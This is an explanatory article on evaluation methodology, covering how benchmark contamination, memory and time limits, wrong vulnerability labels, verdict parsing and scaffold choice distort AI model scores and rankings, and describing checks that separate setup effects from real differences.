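Contamination, which means training on a benchmark's problems or solutions, can turn such faults into an advantage for one model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter, edit_only, that the problem description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the correct detail that Django introduced this parameter around version 4.1. An equally good programmer without that knowledge would have failed the tests.

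OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns for each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some problems or their fixes word for word. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than its identifier.

A model that had seen the hidden requirements of all 31 problems could lead an equally capable model that had seen none of them by 6.2 points, or about 3.5 standard errors by Wang's rule at scores near 80%. This is an upper limit, since all three models that OpenAI questioned had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not measure how much each gained. It says that models that have seen a problem are more likely to solve it, and it no longer reports scores on the benchmark. Its suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, showed fewer signs of contamination but also has many broken problems.

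### Limits on memory and time

Agents install software and run programs while they work, so the machine they run on can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same problems and scaffold. The strictest setting stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the memory recommended for the problem, and the loosest had no cap.

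The model scored six points higher without a resource cap (p < 0.01). Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%, but this explains only part of the gain. Raising the cap to three times the recommended resources cut these failures to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely raised the score by almost four more points, while failures fell by only 1.6 percentage points, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory.

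The largest gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs under fixed settings was also six points. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise but not the effect of a memory limit.

The experiment shows a change in one model's score, not a reversal between two models. If both models run on the same machine and gain equally from extra memory, their order stays the same. The order can change if each company tests its own model on its own machines, or if the models work differently. For example, one Terminal-Bench problem asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. A tight limit favours the second approach, although both are reasonable.

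Anthropic found a smaller effect on 227 SWE-bench problems, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. It advises readers to doubt leads of less than three points on agent benchmarks unless the setups are documented and matched. The three-point threshold is a sensible rule of thumb, but it comes mainly from experiments with Anthropic's own models, and the right threshold will vary between benchmarks.

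Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since acted on these problems. They changed 28 tasks in version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026), and gains were largest where models had been failing because of outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or misleading instructions. Version 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set limits that the strongest models rarely reach. But according to the announcement of that version, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length, and the test runs did not switch on a setting that allows longer output. Its score may therefore understate what it can do, while models that write less are unaffected.

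### Wrong labels

Vulnerability detectors have no tests to pass, so their scores depend on the labels. Most datasets label the earlier version of a function as vulnerable if developers changed the function in a commit that fixed a vulnerability. But the same commit may also rename variables or tidy up unrelated code, so functions that were never vulnerable can be labeled as vulnerable.

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. *VulValidate* (2026) reports another audit, of 100 such functions from each of three datasets:

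| Dataset | Source of the labels | Correct, Croft and colleagues | Correct, audit in *VulValidate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | artificial examples | 100% | – |
| Devign | security fixes, partly checked by hand | 80% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | security fixes | 54% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | security fixes | – | 65% |
| D2A | warnings from an analysis tool | 29% | – |

*Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports a lower figure for Big-Vul, about 25%, from another manual inspection. With samples this small, chance could explain much of the gap between 54% and 39%, but not the gap between 80% and 47% on Devign, which is nearly five standard errors. The audits seem to have used different criteria. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the code was relevant to the reported vulnerability, whether or not anyone could exploit it, and they counted unclear cases as correct. The other audit counted only actual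 vulnerabilities. According to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), Devign's labels took four security researchers 600 hours, so effort alone doesn't settle whether labels are correct.

When Croft and colleagues scored a detector called LineVul on their corrected labels, its precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A. The rate of label errors explains most of that drop. Every function in these test samples was originally labelled vulnerable, so precision started at 100%, and a detector that flagged functions at random would have lost 20%, 46% and 71% respectively. The experiment shows that the scores were inflated, but it does not show that one detector gained more than another.

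On a small test split, a ranking can depend on one or two labels. Suppose that the six vulnerable functions CodeBERT detected on VLC include the four GraphCodeBERT detected, and that the other two were actually harmless. CodeBERT would then have two false alarms, and its F1 would fall from 92.3 to 72.7. GraphCodeBERT's F1 would rise from 72.7 to 88.9, because those two functions would no longer count as misses. If only one of the two labels were wrong, CodeBERT would lead by just 83.3 to 80.0. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the VLC labels. If they were wrong as often as Croft and colleagues found Big-Vul's labels to be, there would be about a 21% chance that both were wrong.

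Duplicates are another source of systematic error. If the same function appears in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by remembering it. In D2A, 98% of functions had a near-copy with the same label. When Croft and colleagues removed the copies shared between the two sets, LineVul's recall on D2A fell from 63% to 5%, while its recall on Big-Vul hardly changed. A detector that memorises well could therefore beat a better one on D2A and lose to it on Big-Vul.

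### Reading the verdict

When a language model does the classifying, someone also has to extract a yes or no from its answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked each model to begin with a fixed verdict line for a simple program to read. They also had three other language models read the full answers and decide whether each one meant yes or no. The median change in the share of correct pairs was only 0.1 points, but the changes for individual models ranged from −11 to +17 points.

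Some of the largest score changes have simple causes. Ministral-3-8B often put its verdict in bold type, and the scoring program failed to recognise 14% of its verdicts. A more tolerant program raised the model's score from 8.3% to 11.4%. One modified version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs, even where its explanation indicated that a function was not vulnerable. It scored 0.6% when graded on its verdict lines and 16% to 18% when graded on its explanations.

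The way verdicts are read from models' answers can reverse a ranking. Going by the verdict lines, GLM-4.7-Flash scores 13.2% and GPT-5.2 scores 11.1%. When gpt-oss-120b reads the same answers, GLM-4.7-Flash scores 5.7% and GPT-5.2 scores 6.4%. The verdict lines are probably the better guide here, because gpt-oss-120b often misread "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable". Each score has an interval of about 2.5 points either way, so neither lead is clear.

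A limit on output length can have a similar effect, because a model may run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers. With 4,096 tokens, that fell to 0.6%, but DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict in 11.0% of its answers. A 4,096-token limit would therefore put DeepSeek-R1 at a disadvantage while barely affecting GPT-5.2.

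Cichoń and Dmitruk measured only a small effect from raising the output limit. GPT-5.2 got six of 90 pairs right with the short limit and eight with a limit of 32,768 tokens, a gain of 2.2 points with an interval from −2.2 to 6.7. They conclude that output length matters less than the choice of model or benchmark, which is probably right for most models. But the interval includes effects larger than many of the gaps between models in their table.

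### Why ordinary intervals miss these errors

The usual standard error treats everything except the problems and the runs as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds the other choices that an evaluator makes. In simplified form, with N items, V versions of the prompt and M models acting as judges,

variance of a score ≈ item variance / N + prompt variance / V + judge variance / M

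Most evaluations use one prompt and one judge. Adding items then reduces only the error from sampling items, so the confidence interval narrows around the result for that particular prompt and judge.

Messing showed this with 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena. Three models judged every pair of answers with five versions of the prompt, and the average over all 15 combinations of model and prompt served as the true value. The ordinary 95% interval from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 contests, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time.

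Choices about test setup and labelling can change rankings and reverse findings. Messing cites Alzahrani and colleagues, who found that small changes to the order of the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, moved models by up to eight places. Baumann and colleagues found that researchers who used language models to label data could have reversed the sign of 68% of their significant results by choosing the labelling model and prompt that gave the result they wanted.

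The effect of prompt wording varies. Four wordings of the MMLU prompt gave average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording explained only 2.7% of the variance. Messing left out a fifth wording, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained by wording to 70%.

Benchmarks that run tests need a scaffold, which many papers call a harness, but not a judge. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models with six scaffolds. The leaderboard's published intervals, which account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 problems, didn't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing also accounted for the choice of problems and for scaffolds suiting some models better than others, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The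 scaffold effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points per model. If it is unrelated between two models, it contributes a standard error of about 4.9 points (√2 × 3.5) to their gap on any one scaffold, and adding problems or runs doesn't reduce it.

A company that has already chosen a scaffold can ignore that figure, because it only needs to know which model works better with that scaffold. The wider interval is appropriate for a claim that one model is better at terminal work in general. Averaging over prompts, judges or scaffolds can't remove a fault that they all share, such as a wrong test, and Messing leaves such faults to checks against correct answers.

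### Telling a setup effect from a real difference

The most direct check is to read the discordant problems, since the whole lead comes from them. On a small benchmark, one person can read them all. The 12–7 split between A and B on HumanEval, for example, has only 19. The reader should hide the models' names and ask why each failing program failed. Jarmak separates two questions: whether the marking system ran properly on the right program, and whether its tests can distinguish good programs from bad ones. Crashes, time limits and missing verdicts belong to the first question, and unstated function names to the second.

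Suppose that in three of A's 12 wins, B's program was correct and the test was wrong. Both models should then pass those three problems, so the split becomes 9–7 and A's lead shrinks from five problems to two. The reader has to examine B's seven wins just as closely, because checking only A's wins would find only the errors that hurt B.

This check misses incorrect programs that pass the tests. If both models pass a problem but A's program is wrong, the problem doesn't look discordant. It therefore makes sense to also run extra tests on problems that both models pass, as EvalPlus and UTBoost do.

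A second check is to rerun both models with another scaffold and looser limits on time, memory and output. The evaluator should test, problem by problem, whether the lead changes between setups, rather than whether it is significant in each. Agreement between two scaffolds is useful but limited evidence, because by Messing's figure, averaging over two would cut the scaffold's part of the standard error only from 4.9 points to 3.5. The evaluator should also have a second program read the verdicts in stored answers, since this requires no new runs by the models.

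A third check is to remove disputed problems, which reduces precision only slightly. Without the 82 problems that OpenAI found faulty, SWE-bench Verified would have 418 left, and its standard errors would grow by about 9%. Someone who doesn't know which model benefits should draw up the list. If A solves five more of the disputed problems than B and the two are level on the rest, A's lead probably comes from the faults. If a test can be repaired, the evaluator can keep the problem. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now regrade stored results when a test changes, and rerun the models only when a problem or the agent's environment changes.

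The second and third checks catch different faults:

| Source of the lead | After a rerun in a second setup | After removing disputed problems |
|---|---|---|
| wrong tests or labels | stays | shrinks |
| limits on memory, time or output | shrinks | stays |
| a faulty reading of the verdicts | shrinks if the second setup reads them differently | stays |
| leaked solutions | stays | shrinks only where the problems were faulty |
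| a real difference in ability | stays | stays |

A lead caused by leaked solutions can pass both checks and look exactly like a real difference. To rule it out, the evaluator needs problems that neither model can have seen, because they were kept private or written after both models finished training.
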